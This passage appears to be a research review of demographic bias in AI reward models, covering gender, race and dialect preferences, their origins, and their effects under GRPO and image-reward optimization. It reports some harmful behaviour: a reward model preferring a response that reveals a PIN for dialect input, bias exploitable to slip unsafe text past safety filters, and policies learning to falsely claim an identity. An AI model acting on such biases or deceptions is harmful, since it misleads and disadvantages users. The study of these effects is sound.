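Black people found the texts more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the models were noticeably more likely to call a text offensive when told to judge as a woman. This shift seems to reflect a common belief about how women react, which these data don't support.

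The politeness results show that a model can match a group's ratings more closely without understanding the group. Without a profile, the models rated the texts as less polite than people did (0.38 compared with 0.58). Profiles tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match for most groups. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's difference from the average. For example, Asian people rated the texts as slightly less polite than average, but the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite.

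The effect also depends on the task. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to assess essays as a person of a given race, age and gender. Its score for telling harmful essays from legitimate arguments was 0.786 both without a persona and as an African man in his twenties or thirties, but 0.754 as an Arab man in his sixties or seventies. This test measures agreement with a single correct label, so it can't show whether the model judged the essays as people in those groups would.

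Labels that describe a text's author, as Kumar and colleagues' prefixes do, can have different effects from instructions about whose view to take. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave language-model judges the supposed gender or age of a text's author. Gender had almost no effect on their verdicts, and the small changes went in both directions. Age had a strong effect. Neither result shows how the judges would have behaved if told to be a woman or an older person.

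More specific information about the user seems to work better than demographic labels. In a preliminary experiment, *P-GenRM* (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 model either people's own descriptions of what they wanted from a chatbot or a persona that o3 had inferred for each user. Both made o3 more accurate at judging responses for those people. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels. Developers who want a reward model to reflect a user's preferences would probably do better to ask about them than to guess them from the user's race or gender.

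## Do reward models agree on whom they favour, and where does the direction come from?

Reward models disagree about gender. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave five of them the same 240 pairs of sentences, one scored the version with "he" higher in 73% of pairs, another scored the version with "she" higher in 65%, and a third had no clear preference. Reward models agree more about dialect, at least on machine-translated text, where all 17 models that Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested in *Rejected Dialects* favoured mainstream English over African American Language. Preference data can set the direction of the shift, but the underlying pretrained model also affects it.

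### "He" and "she" in the same sentence

In one of the WinoGender pairs that Ghazaryan and Dönmez used, the prompt is "The technician told the customer that" and the two responses are "she could pay with cash" and "he could pay with cash". The scores are directly comparable because both responses follow the same prompt.

The table gives results for five highly ranked reward models. Positive log-odds mean the model favours "she". The last column comes from a second run with an added instruction. The percentages and InternLM2-7B's interval are calculated from the published log-odds.

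| Reward model | "She" scores higher | Log-odds | 95% interval | Log-odds with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 26.7% | −1.012 | −1.31 to −0.73 | −0.440 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 46.7% | −0.134 | −0.39 to +0.12 | +0.134 |
| ArmoRM | 50.8% | +0.033 | −0.22 to +0.29 | −0.354 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60.4% | +0.423 | +0.16 to +0.68 | +0.565 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 64.6% | +0.601 | +0.34 to +0.87 | +0.828 |

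Skywork-8B gave the "he" version the higher average score in about three quarters of the 60 occupations, while ArmoRM favoured each version in about half.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also ran the test on a wider set of 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the others were language models trained directly on preferences, whose own probabilities can serve as scores. Of the 16 reward models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six had no clear preference. The log-odds ranged from −1.29 to +1.19, meaning "she" won 22% of pairs in one model and 77% in another. A model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had almost no correlation with the size of its gender preference, so choosing a high-scoring model doesn't help avoid gender bias.

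The same 16 models are much more consistent on gender stereotypes. On StereoSet, 12 of them significantly preferred the stereotypical continuation in the gender category, and none significantly preferred the opposite. The two results are compatible because a model that favours "she" for nurses and "he" for surgeons prefers stereotypes but may have no overall preference between the pronouns. ArmoRM appears neutral on WinoGender, yet it scored the stereotypical continuation higher in about two thirds of StereoSet's gender pairs, a larger share than for any of the other four models in the table.

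### How much does the wording matter?

Reward models trained on conversations rarely have to score sentence fragments, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated the test with the instruction "Complete the following sentence." before each fragment. Skywork-8B's log-odds moved closer to zero, from −1.012 to −0.440, which means "he" scored higher in 61% of pairs instead of 73%. In each of the five models, between 9% and 32% of individual decisions changed, though some of those changes are probably rounding noise.

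The three models with a clear preference still favoured the same pronoun when the wording changed. Skywork-8B favoured "he", and InternLM2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B favoured "she" slightly more than before. Among the models that had seemed neutral, ArmoRM now fairly clearly favoured "he", with an interval of roughly −0.61 to −0.10. INF-ORM-70B's estimate changed sign, though neither of its estimates is distinguishable from zero. Testing one wording is therefore not enough to show that a model is unbiased.

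The instruction changed the position of "they" even more. Without it, Skywork-8B ranked "he" over "they" in 59% of pairs and "they" over "she" in 57%. With it, the model ranked "they" over "she" in 64% of pairs and over "he" in 57%. All five models scored "they" above both gendered pronouns with the instruction, although for INF-ORM-70B the margin over "she" was slight.

### Dialect instead of a label

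People's writing can reveal their identity even when they don't state it. African American Language is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and converted the text from mainstream English into it with two rule-based programs. The first changes the grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the second respells words to match their pronunciation in the dialect. Speakers of the dialect had earlier found each grammar rule at least 91% accurate. They rated the respelling program high for preserving meaning (4.69 out of 5) but only middling for naturalness (3.01).

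In the comparison closest to the prefix test, the study keeps the prompt in African American Language and compares mainstream English and African American Language versions of the same response. All 17 reward models gave the mainstream version a higher average score, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.34 and 0.85. They did the same, by similar amounts, when the prompt was in mainstream English. Training on these scores would reward a policy for answering in mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American Language.

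The direction is much less clear for text written by people. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs without a prompt, most of them tweets in African American Language with mainstream versions written by people. Nine of the 17 models scored the African American Language version significantly higher, six favoured the mainstream version and two had no clear preference. SOLAR favoured mainstream English by 0.47 on the converted text but African American Language by 0.65 on the human-written text.

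Mire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tweets, which don't much resemble the responses reward models usually score. The conversion may explain the difference equally well. If the conversion programs produce awkward text, the reward models may be penalizing the awkwardness rather than the dialect. In that case, agreement among 17 models on converted text wouldn't be good evidence of how they treat real speakers.

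The conversion also made all 17 models less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly ranked a refusal first for the mainstream question about the partner's PIN, but preferred the response that gave the PIN as "1234" when the question was converted.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) varied the dialect of the prompt. Ten reward models scored the correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem written in a mainstream dialect and once in African American Language. On average, answers scored higher after the mainstream version for algorithm problems (+0.43), but slightly higher after the African American Language version for logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14). Mathematics showed no clear difference. Elle calls this an incoherent dialect bias, but mixed signs are unsurprising because scores under different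 prompts don't share a scale.

Elle's other test doesn't have this problem. In it, reward models score single words or word fragments as answers to a request for the greatest thing ever. Each fragment occurs in only one kind of text. Fragments from dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than mainstream ones such as "Calculate" and "regardless". But the fragments also differ in meaning, and some may score lower because they are bad answers to the question, as "Calculate" is.

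Research on language models suggests that the penalty for African American Language in converted text and the Reddit-trained models' preference for "I am black" can occur together. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. Reward models may have the same split. Kumar and colleagues tested only the label and Mire and colleagues only the dialect, on different models, so their results can't confirm it.

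The test format could also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when a language model sees both texts together than when it judges them one at a time. Kumar and colleagues put both labelled copies into one input, while Mire and colleagues scored each version separately. If the finding carries over to reward models, the side-by-side format may explain some of Kumar and colleagues' very lopsided winrates.

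### Agreeing with a group is different from rewarding its voice

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, examined nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. They measured how often a reward model agrees with a group's members about which response is better, and how highly it scores responses written in the group's voice, two measures that are easy to confuse.

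To measure agreement, Li and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people around the world reported their demographics and rated chatbot responses. For each of nine reward models, they calculated how often the model ranked two responses the same way as the person who rated them. They then took the difference in agreement rates between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

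| Attribute | Gap in agreement across the nine models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Measuring the gap between the highest and lowest rates exaggerates differences for attributes with many groups. With ten religious groups, some of them probably small, chance alone can produce a large gap. For example, RISE-Judge's 10.1-point gap between religions wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22), but its 8.4-point gap between ethnic groups was.

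Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of different demographic groups, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers given as a white person averaged −5.47, compared with −5.79 as a Black person and −6.33 as an Indigenous person. Answers given as a woman or a man scored similarly, at −5.47 and −5.57, while those given as a non-binary person averaged −6.02. Answers given as a non-religious person scored −6.33, as a Christian −6.94 and as a Muslim −7.08.

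Li and colleagues conclude that reward models favour the perspectives of some groups, but the scores are at least as informative about GPT-4o, which wrote a different answer for each group. An answer may have scored lower because it was vaguer, more extreme or simply worse. Language models also tend to exaggerate differences between groups when they take on a demographic role, as Occhipinti and colleagues found with ratings of offensiveness. A test of real perspectives would need answers written by members of each group.

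Reward models are more alike in which groups' survey answers they match. Elle's 2025 study ranked demographic groups by how well each of seven reward models matched their opinions. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was higher for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but only 0.30 for ethnicity.

The reward models may agree simply because each gives similar scores to all the possible answers. Such scores will most closely match the answers of groups whose members are evenly divided, so several of these models would rank the groups in much the same order without having learned anyone's views.

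### Which of these results can be compared?

| Study | Reward models | Cue | Placement | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Six, trained on Reddit votes | "I am a woman." and similar | Response | Women over men; Black over white |
| Kumar and colleagues | Six, trained on Anthropic's data | "I am a woman." and similar | Response | Women level or slightly ahead; white over Black |
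| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | Skywork-8B | Pronoun | Response | Men |
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | Eurus-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B | Pronoun | Response | Women |
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | ArmoRM, INF-ORM-70B | Pronoun | Response | Neither |
| Mire and colleagues | 17 | Dialect, converted by software | Response | Mainstream English in all 17 |
| Mire and colleagues | The same 17 | Dialect, written by people | Response, no prompt | African American Language in nine, mainstream English in six |
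| Li and colleagues | Open reward models | GPT-4o writing as a group member | Response | White; women slightly over men |
| Demir and colleagues | Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Race or gender label | Prompt | White; men |
| Elle (2026) | Ten | Dialect | Prompt | Depends on the task |

The WinoGender results are comparable because every model scored the same sentences in the same way. Mire and colleagues' two rows use the same models on different text, so comparing them shows how much the text matters. Kumar and colleagues' two rows share prefixes and base models but differ in both the training data and the answers scored.

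Comparisons between studies are much weaker because their tests differ. "I am a woman." describes the person who wrote the advice, while "she" in a WinoGender sentence may describe a technician's customer. A reward model could favour women in one case and men in the other without being inconsistent. Li and colleagues' test also changes the content of the answer along with the group.

The two prompt-side rows shouldn't count as evidence for either side, because they compare scores across prompts. The two Skywork results both favour men, but they come from different models and different cues, so they may not be connected.

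### Evidence that preference data set the direction

Kumar and colleagues tried to find where the direction comes from by measuring preferences before any preference training. They showed each base model a question and two labelled copies of an answer, followed by a sentence that ended "the better response is Response". They then compared the probability of "1" as the next word between the two orders of the copies.

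Before training on the Reddit data, the models favoured different groups. Flan-T5-large strongly preferred "white" to "Hispanic", for example, while Falcon 7B preferred "Hispanic" to "white". Each model's preferences were fairly consistent across the Reddit forums, so they weren't just noise. After training, all the models favoured "woman" among the gender prefixes and, somewhat less uniformly, "black" among the race prefixes. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the data.

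The best evidence for that explanation is that different base models converged when trained on the same data. The same base models ended up with a different order on Anthropic's data, so it is unlikely that they converged only because any preference training brings out a tendency they share. The design still can't separate the effect of people's choices from the effect of the text being scored.

The results don't show how much of the base model's original preference remained after training, because the measurements before and after training use different outputs. The earlier measurements come from the model's next-word probabilities, while the trained reward model's scores come from a new scoring layer. A preference may show up in one of these outputs and not in the other.

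Li and colleagues offer some further support. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B both start from Mistral, but their gaps in agreement are 8.1 and 5.1 points respectively between locations, and 11.1 and 6.6 by English proficiency. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the preference data, which is plausible, but the two models also have different training objectives.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) suspect that the cause is, more specifically, harmlessness training, because group names often appear in hateful text that raters reject. They scored every word and word fragment in ten reward models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" References to identity groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people", tended to score low. In one small model, "blacks" was near the bottom of the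 list, close to "killers". This explanation would fit the link between group names and refusals that Chehbouni and colleagues found, but Christian and colleagues didn't retrain any models to test it.

### Evidence that the base model matters

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared how ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models, ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and with communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate (d between 0.40 and 0.43).

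The language models that the reward models were built on already showed the same pattern. Even before instruction tuning, Llama ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma did.

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and training settings. The two reward models' scores were far apart at first. Training brought them closer by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words. When the models were trained on the 77,000 comparisons in Skywork's preference dataset, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed.

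Training on more data reduced the difference between the first two model families. With 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback, it took about 100,000 to largely remove the difference. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two. Two publicly available reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

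The two reward models in each pair differ only in their base model, so this design can identify the base model's effect. It doesn't show that demographic preferences behave the same way, since the words concern values and don't name any groups.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez provide weaker but more directly relevant evidence. Among 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes. This relationship disappeared within base-model families, where the correlations were −0.06 and −0.01. Base-model family therefore predicted stereotype avoidance better than RewardBench scores did. But newer families also tend to come with newer preference data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

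### What about models that share data?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez point out that their five reward models differ on WinoGender even though their preference data partly overlaps. If the data determined the direction of gender preference, models with overlapping data should agree. They infer that gender preference is mostly a quirk of individual training runs rather than a systematic property of the data.

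Their own results count less against the data explanation than this suggests. The clearest overlap in training data is between Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B, whose data derive from Skywork's. Both lean towards "he", though INF-ORM-70B's lean could be chance. A larger Skywork model, built on Gemma and trained on the same preference data as Skywork-8B, also favours "he" (−0.55). The two models that clearly favour "she", Eurus-RM-7B and InternLM2-7B, were trained on other datasets.

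The wider pool contains a better example of models that share a dataset but differ in direction. Eurus-RM-7B was trained partly on the UltraFeedback dataset and favours "she" (+0.60). UltraRM-13B, which was released with that dataset, strongly favours "he" (−1.21). A third model trained on UltraFeedback, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is close to neutral (+0.18).

AI2 also released two reward models with 70 billion parameters. The one built on Llama's instruction-tuned model favours "he" (−0.42), while the one built on AI2's Tulu 3 has the strongest preference for "she" in the pool (+1.19). That suggests the starting model matters, although other details of their training may differ too.

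None of these comparisons can show that the direction varies by chance between training runs. Showing that would require training the same base model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, and getting different directions.

### Can both explanations be right?

The findings of the two main studies can both be true, partly because the studies measured different things. Kumar and colleagues found that reward models converged on the same direction, while Christian and colleagues found that a difference in size persisted. Two models can both favour "woman" over "man" and still differ greatly in how much the label counts, as Kumar and colleagues' models did on legal advice.

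Another likely reason is that preference data contain much more information about some cues than others. Reddit users often introduce themselves before giving advice, so votes on their comments contain plenty of information about how personal openings relate to popularity. Ordinary preference data contain little about whether "freedom" is a greater thing than "love", or whether a technician's customer should be "he" or "she". When the data contain little about a cue, the reward model's scores depend on what it learned in pretraining or on chance differences in training. This could explain why Kumar and colleagues' models converged after fewer than 36,000 comparisons on each forum, while Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 to remove most of the gap between theirs.

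If this account is right, Kumar and colleagues' Reddit-trained models should agree on whether "I am a woman." raises or lowers the scores of Reddit answers, but disagree on which pronouns score higher in WinoGender, where their training constrains the scores less. Scoring the WinoGender sentences with those six models would be an easy first check.

A fuller experiment would combine several base models with several preference datasets, repeat each combination with different random seeds, and score the same texts with every model. Three base models, three datasets and five seeds would take 45 training runs, which is manageable with models of two or three billion parameters like those Christian and colleagues used. The direction would come from the data if the favoured group changed with the dataset, and from the base model if it changed with the base model. If it changed between seeds, Ghazaryan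 and Dönmez would be right that it is a quirk of the training run.

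## What does the direction say about harm?

The direction of a shift shows which label a reward model's scores favour. Who gains or loses depends on whom the label describes and how a developer uses the scores. For example, a reward model that favours answers beginning "I am a woman." may not benefit women who use a chatbot trained on its scores.

### Why report the direction?

Kumar and colleagues argue that developers need to know the direction of a shift to see how a bias might show up in practice. The average magnitude alone doesn't show whose texts a reward model scores lower.

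Guessing the direction from familiar biases doesn't work. A developer who assumed that a Reddit-trained reward model favoured men, and added points to answers labelled "woman" to correct this, would have made the imbalance worse.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests six chat models from the Gemma, Gemini, GPT, Claude and QwQ families for biases that affect their decisions without appearing in their stated reasoning. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured female candidates, and all 21 race or ethnicity biases favoured candidates from minority groups. One proposed cause is that safety training meant to prevent unfair outcomes for marginalized groups overcorrects, but the study has no direct evidence for this. Testing it would require comparing a base model with its trained version, or checking whether the preference for women also holds for jobs that men mostly do, such as engineering.

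Reward models trained on Anthropic's data favoured "white" over "black", and Skywork-8B favoured "he" over "she". It would therefore be an equally poor default to assume that reward models favour women and minorities.

### Whom does the label describe?

The 90.5% winrate for "woman" on legal advice shows that the reward model scores advice higher when it seems to come from a woman. This isn't evidence that women who ask for legal advice get better answers.

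Kumar and colleagues write that prefix bias "is not inherently problematic", and they worry more about people exploiting it, for example to get unsafe text past a safety mechanism. This is a sensible general position, since an author's background can be a good reason to trust some kinds of advice. It is harder to defend for the legal-advice model, because the right way to recover a rental deposit doesn't depend on the adviser's gender, yet swapping the gender labels between two answers changed accuracy by 15 points.

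The table shows what each kind of preference can do in four common uses of reward scores.

| Use of the scores | Preference for a label on the answer | Constant preference for one group's prompts | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking people's answers to one question | Moves authors who state their group up or down | No effect | Favours answers that fit the asker's group |
| Filtering data with a fixed cut-off | Changes which authors' texts remain | Changes how many examples mention each group of users | Keeps more tailored answers |
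| Choosing the best of several samples | Favours samples that claim the label | No effect | Favours tailored samples |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Rewards the policy for claiming the label | No effect | Rewards the policy for tailoring |

The sign is easiest to interpret when a website ranks texts that people wrote. If a forum sorted comments with a Reddit-trained reward model, commenters who mentioned being women would tend to move above men and people who didn't mention their gender. Readers of any gender would lose whenever a worse comment rose to the top. Anyone who knew the sign would also know which sentence to add to game the ranking, whether or not it was true.

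When a chatbot picks the best of several samples, a preference for "woman" matters only if some of the samples claim to come from a woman. The chatbot would then make that false claim to men and women alike. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because it can only reinforce an opening that the policy sometimes writes. In both cases the likely harm is deception or worse advice for everyone, rather than better treatment for female users than for male ones.

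A constant preference for one group's prompts matters when a filter uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose scores for answers to white users follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter keeps the top half of these answers. If scores for answers to black users are 0.24 lower, as Demir and colleagues estimated for their reward model, the filter keeps only 41% of them. A stricter cut-off that keeps 10% of the answers to white users keeps about 6% of the answers to black users. If the standard deviation were 5, the gap would be much smaller, and the first cut-off would keep 50% of the answers to white users and 48% of the answers to black users.

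Even then, the sign of the shift isn't enough to determine who is worse off. The filtered data would contain fewer examples of black users asking for help, so a model trained on it would have less training in helping them. But those examples would be better on average, because an answer with a lowered score has to be better to pass the filter.

### What GRPO cancels

In Demir and colleagues' experiments, GRPO standardized each reward rᵢ within a group of 16 answers to the same prompt:

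z(rᵢ) = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here m is the mean of the group's rewards, s is their standard deviation, and ε (0.0001) prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive z more likely and answers with a negative z less likely.

Suppose a reward model adds a constant c to every reward under prompts that mention a white user. The group's mean also rises by c, and its standard deviation stays the same:

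z(rᵢ + c) = (rᵢ + c − (m + c)) / (s + ε) = z(rᵢ)

The constant has no effect on training, but an own-prompt bonus does, because answers to the same prompt differ in how closely they fit the demographic group it mentions. If tᵢ measures that fit and t̄ is its average over the answers to that prompt, a bonus of size b changes an answer's score relative to the mean by b(tᵢ − t̄). The bonus therefore cancels out only if all the answers fit equally well.

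The table gives a made-up example with four answers to a woman's question about mortgages.

| Answer | Reward | Standardized reward | Standardized after adding 0.24 to all four | Standardized after adding 0.5 to B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, general | 2.0 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +0.68 |
| B: fairly thorough, tailored to women | 1.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.88 |
| C: thin, tailored to women | 1.2 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +0.10 |
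| D: vague, general | 0.8 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.66 |

With the bonus, training reinforces B more than the better answer A, and it reinforces C instead of discouraging it. This bonus is larger than the roughly 0.15 that Demir and colleagues measured for gender. A bonus of 0.15 would leave A with the highest reward but still raise the standardized rewards of B and C.

Under a man's prompt, answers tailored to men would get the bonus instead. GRPO therefore cancels the part of the shift that favours one group's prompts. The part it keeps favours neither group's prompts but pushes the answers to men and women apart, and it doesn't determine which group gets the worse answers. A developer who knew only that male prompts scored higher in 73.8% of comparisons couldn't predict whom GRPO would harm.

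The bonus could be larger for one group than for the other. Demir and colleagues' calculation can't show this, because they assume both groups get the same bonus and estimate only the average.

### What happened to a model trained with ordinary GRPO

Demir and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, for 1,000 steps with ordinary GRPO and a Skywork reward model. They started from the same low-bias version of the model that had written the answers for their reward-model test. Every training prompt mentioned a race or gender that shouldn't affect the answer.

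One of their tests was DiscrimEval, in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They used 70 scenarios, each with a 30-year-old black or white man or woman, and calculated the log-odds of "yes". The gap between two groups is the difference in their average log-odds. For example, a gap of 0.5 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 62%.

Ordinary GRPO widened the DiscrimEval gap during training and ended with the largest gap of the five training methods compared. The other four were designed to keep answers consistent across groups. Ordinary GRPO also ended with the lowest accuracy on questions from another benchmark, Difference Awareness, that call for equal treatment. Demir and colleagues discuss the size of the gap but not which group the decisions favoured, so the result doesn't show whether the model inherited the reward model's preference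 for white and male prompts.

In another test, three language models scored open-ended answers on whether they would give the other group the same advice, assume the same ability, keep the same tone and avoid needless remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO lowered the scores on all four criteria while raising the general reward.

These scores are noisy. On answers from the starting model, all three judges gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance (a weighted kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most scores were near the top of the scale, which makes agreement by chance likely. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, though it wouldn't remove a bias the judges share.

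In one sample, the GRPO-trained model gave general advice when someone asked how to help their "white grandma" choose a Medicare plan. For a "black grandma", it recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support", warned about disparities in care, and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". This pair of answers scored 46.88 out of 100 for invariance. A question about how female chefs train prompted a remark that women excel at plant-based cuisine.

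The black grandmother's family asked how to choose a plan, and the model based its answer partly on her race. The answer wasn't necessarily less careful, and its information about disparities might even help them. A direction such as "white over black" doesn't capture the harm of basing an answer partly on race.

Demir and colleagues also tested whether these differences affect the reward. They took answers written for men, changed the gendered words, and compared them with answers written for women, using the reward model to score both sets under the female prompt. They ran the same test for the other three groups. Before GRPO, the two sets of scores were almost the same. Afterwards, answers written for a group scored higher under that group's prompt than converted answers did. The advantage was 0.41 to 0.97 points under a training method designed to prevent it, and larger for all four groups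 under ordinary GRPO. The policy had learned the kind of tailoring that an own-prompt bonus rewards.

But results on another benchmark, BBQ, suggested almost the opposite. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. After ordinary GRPO training, the model was more accurate than the starting model when the text contained the answer, and it stereotyped less when the text didn't. A developer who used only BBQ would have concluded that training had reduced bias.

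The experiment is good evidence that ordinary GRPO can make a policy's answers to different groups diverge, but it covers only one reward model and one small policy. It also didn't include a reward model without an own-prompt bonus, so we can't tell how much of the effect the bonus caused.

### When favouring images of women harms women

Reward models for images show more clearly that a favoured group can still be harmed. *Bias at the End of the Score* covers image generators that start from random noise. The researchers left each generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted its starting noise to raise a reward model's score, which shows what kinds of images the reward model scores highly.

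With the reward model PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects. The prompts, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", contained no request for unsafe content or exposed skin.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that PickScore also slightly favours women. When they used it to score images of men and women doing the same things, the images of women scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on average. Optimizing for the same scores sexualized the women in the images, so the direction of the shift alone doesn't show whether women benefit.

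Other reward models reduced racial diversity. *Bias at the End of the Score* started with images of people from specific groups and used neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimization with HPS, a classifier labelled the subject as white in 89.2% of the images that had shown non-white people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Subjects who started as white overwhelmingly kept that label. Minimizing the reward instead mostly left non-white subjects' labels unchanged, so the scores were probably responsible for the change. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classifier used CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP.

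A higher score can also be unfavorable. An image's score partly reflects how well it fits the prompt, so a high score under the prompt "dishonest" means the model matched the person in the image to that description. HPS and ImageReward ranked white subjects highest under both positive and negative prompts. VQAScore ranked white subjects above black ones for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Averaging the two kinds of prompt could hide this bias and make VQAScore look neutral.

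### Does the trained model inherit the direction?

For gender in generated videos, a reward model's preference carries over to the generator trained with it. Cai and colleagues measured several reward models' preferences between images of men and women, then used each one to train the same video generator. They gave the generator prompts such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies" and counted how often it showed a man. The shares below are calculated from their published scores.

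| Reward model used for training | Reward model's preference (positive favours men) | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The direction matches in all five cases. The last two rows are the best evidence because Cai and colleagues trained these reward models on the same images with opposite labels. Each dataset had 2.94 million pairs showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man was always labeled as better in one dataset, and the woman in the other. Since little else differed between the two reward models, the labels must have caused the difference between 98% and 65%.

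The size of a reward model's preference poorly predicted how much it shifted the videos. HPSv2.1 favoured women by 0.10, yet it shifted the videos slightly more than the reward model built to favour them by 0.74. Without a neutral reward model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of HPSv2.1's shift came from its small preference and how much from other effects of the training.

After training with a reward model that favoured women, the generator still showed men in 61% to 69% of its videos because it had started with such a strong male skew.

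The direction for ethnicity didn't carry over in the same way. HPSv2.1 scored images of Latino people highest and images of white people slightly below average. Cai and colleagues report that training with it reduced the overrepresentation of white people from 0.64 to 0.43 on their scale. But the published values are consistent only if the scale measures the distance from an equal share among the groups that appeared in the videos, of which there were four before training and two afterwards. On that reading, white people went from about 89% of the videos to 93%, which fits the fall in the paper's diversity index.

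No recognizable Latino people appeared before or after training when the prompt didn't specify an ethnicity. The reward model's preference for Latino people may have had no visible effect because training can't easily reinforce something the generator almost never produces.

There is also evidence from language models, though with a deliberately added bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name. Women held at least 90% of one job and at most 10% of the other. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels that went against gender stereotypes and trained reward models on the altered labels. They then used those reward models to pick the best responses and fine-tuned language models on those responses.

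The more labels they flipped, the more often the fine-tuned models recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which weren't part of the training. For people with women's names, the models became more likely to suggest films that women had rated higher, and likewise for men. The results were similar for all three base models, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B.

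This added bias works like an own-prompt bonus, since the job that women mostly do gains under a woman's name and the other job gains under a man's. The result shows that a stereotype in preference labels can pass through a reward model into a language model, but not what happens when a reward model simply scores "woman" higher than "man".

No published study appears to have tested whether the direction of a reward model's shift in response to a demographic prefix carries over to a language model trained on it. Kumar and colleagues warn that the bias may spread, but they trained only reward models. A direct test could copy Cai and colleagues' design, training one reward model to favour answers labelled "woman" and another to favour the same answers labelled "man". Researchers could then train a language model with each reward model, count how often each language model claims to be a woman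 or a man, and separately compare its answers to female and male users.

### When should the scores differ?

Demir and colleagues sorted their 2,582 prompt pairs into three classes by whether the race or gender in the prompt should affect the answer.

| Class | Share of pairs | What the two answers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 67% | Give the same advice in the same tone |
| Dependent | 15% | Differ, because the group changes what a correct answer contains |
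| Agnostic | 18% | Either differ or stay the same |

A pair counts as dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answers must list different people, if the group changes a health or risk assessment, or if the user needs a resource that differs between groups. Even among pairs based on health questions, only 87 of 1,144 met this standard.

Whether an own-prompt bonus is a fault depends on the class of prompt. When a user asks for female or male filmmakers, the bonus is necessary because without it the reward model's score would not reflect the request. Any such bonus on a cooking question is suspect.

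Ordinary GRPO didn't improve warranted tailoring either. When Demir and colleagues included dependent pairs in training, the judges' scores for its answers to these pairs fell, mainly because the answers used the demographic information less sensibly and had a less suitable tone. So the extra tailoring on invariant prompts wasn't simply a side effect of better answers where the group mattered.

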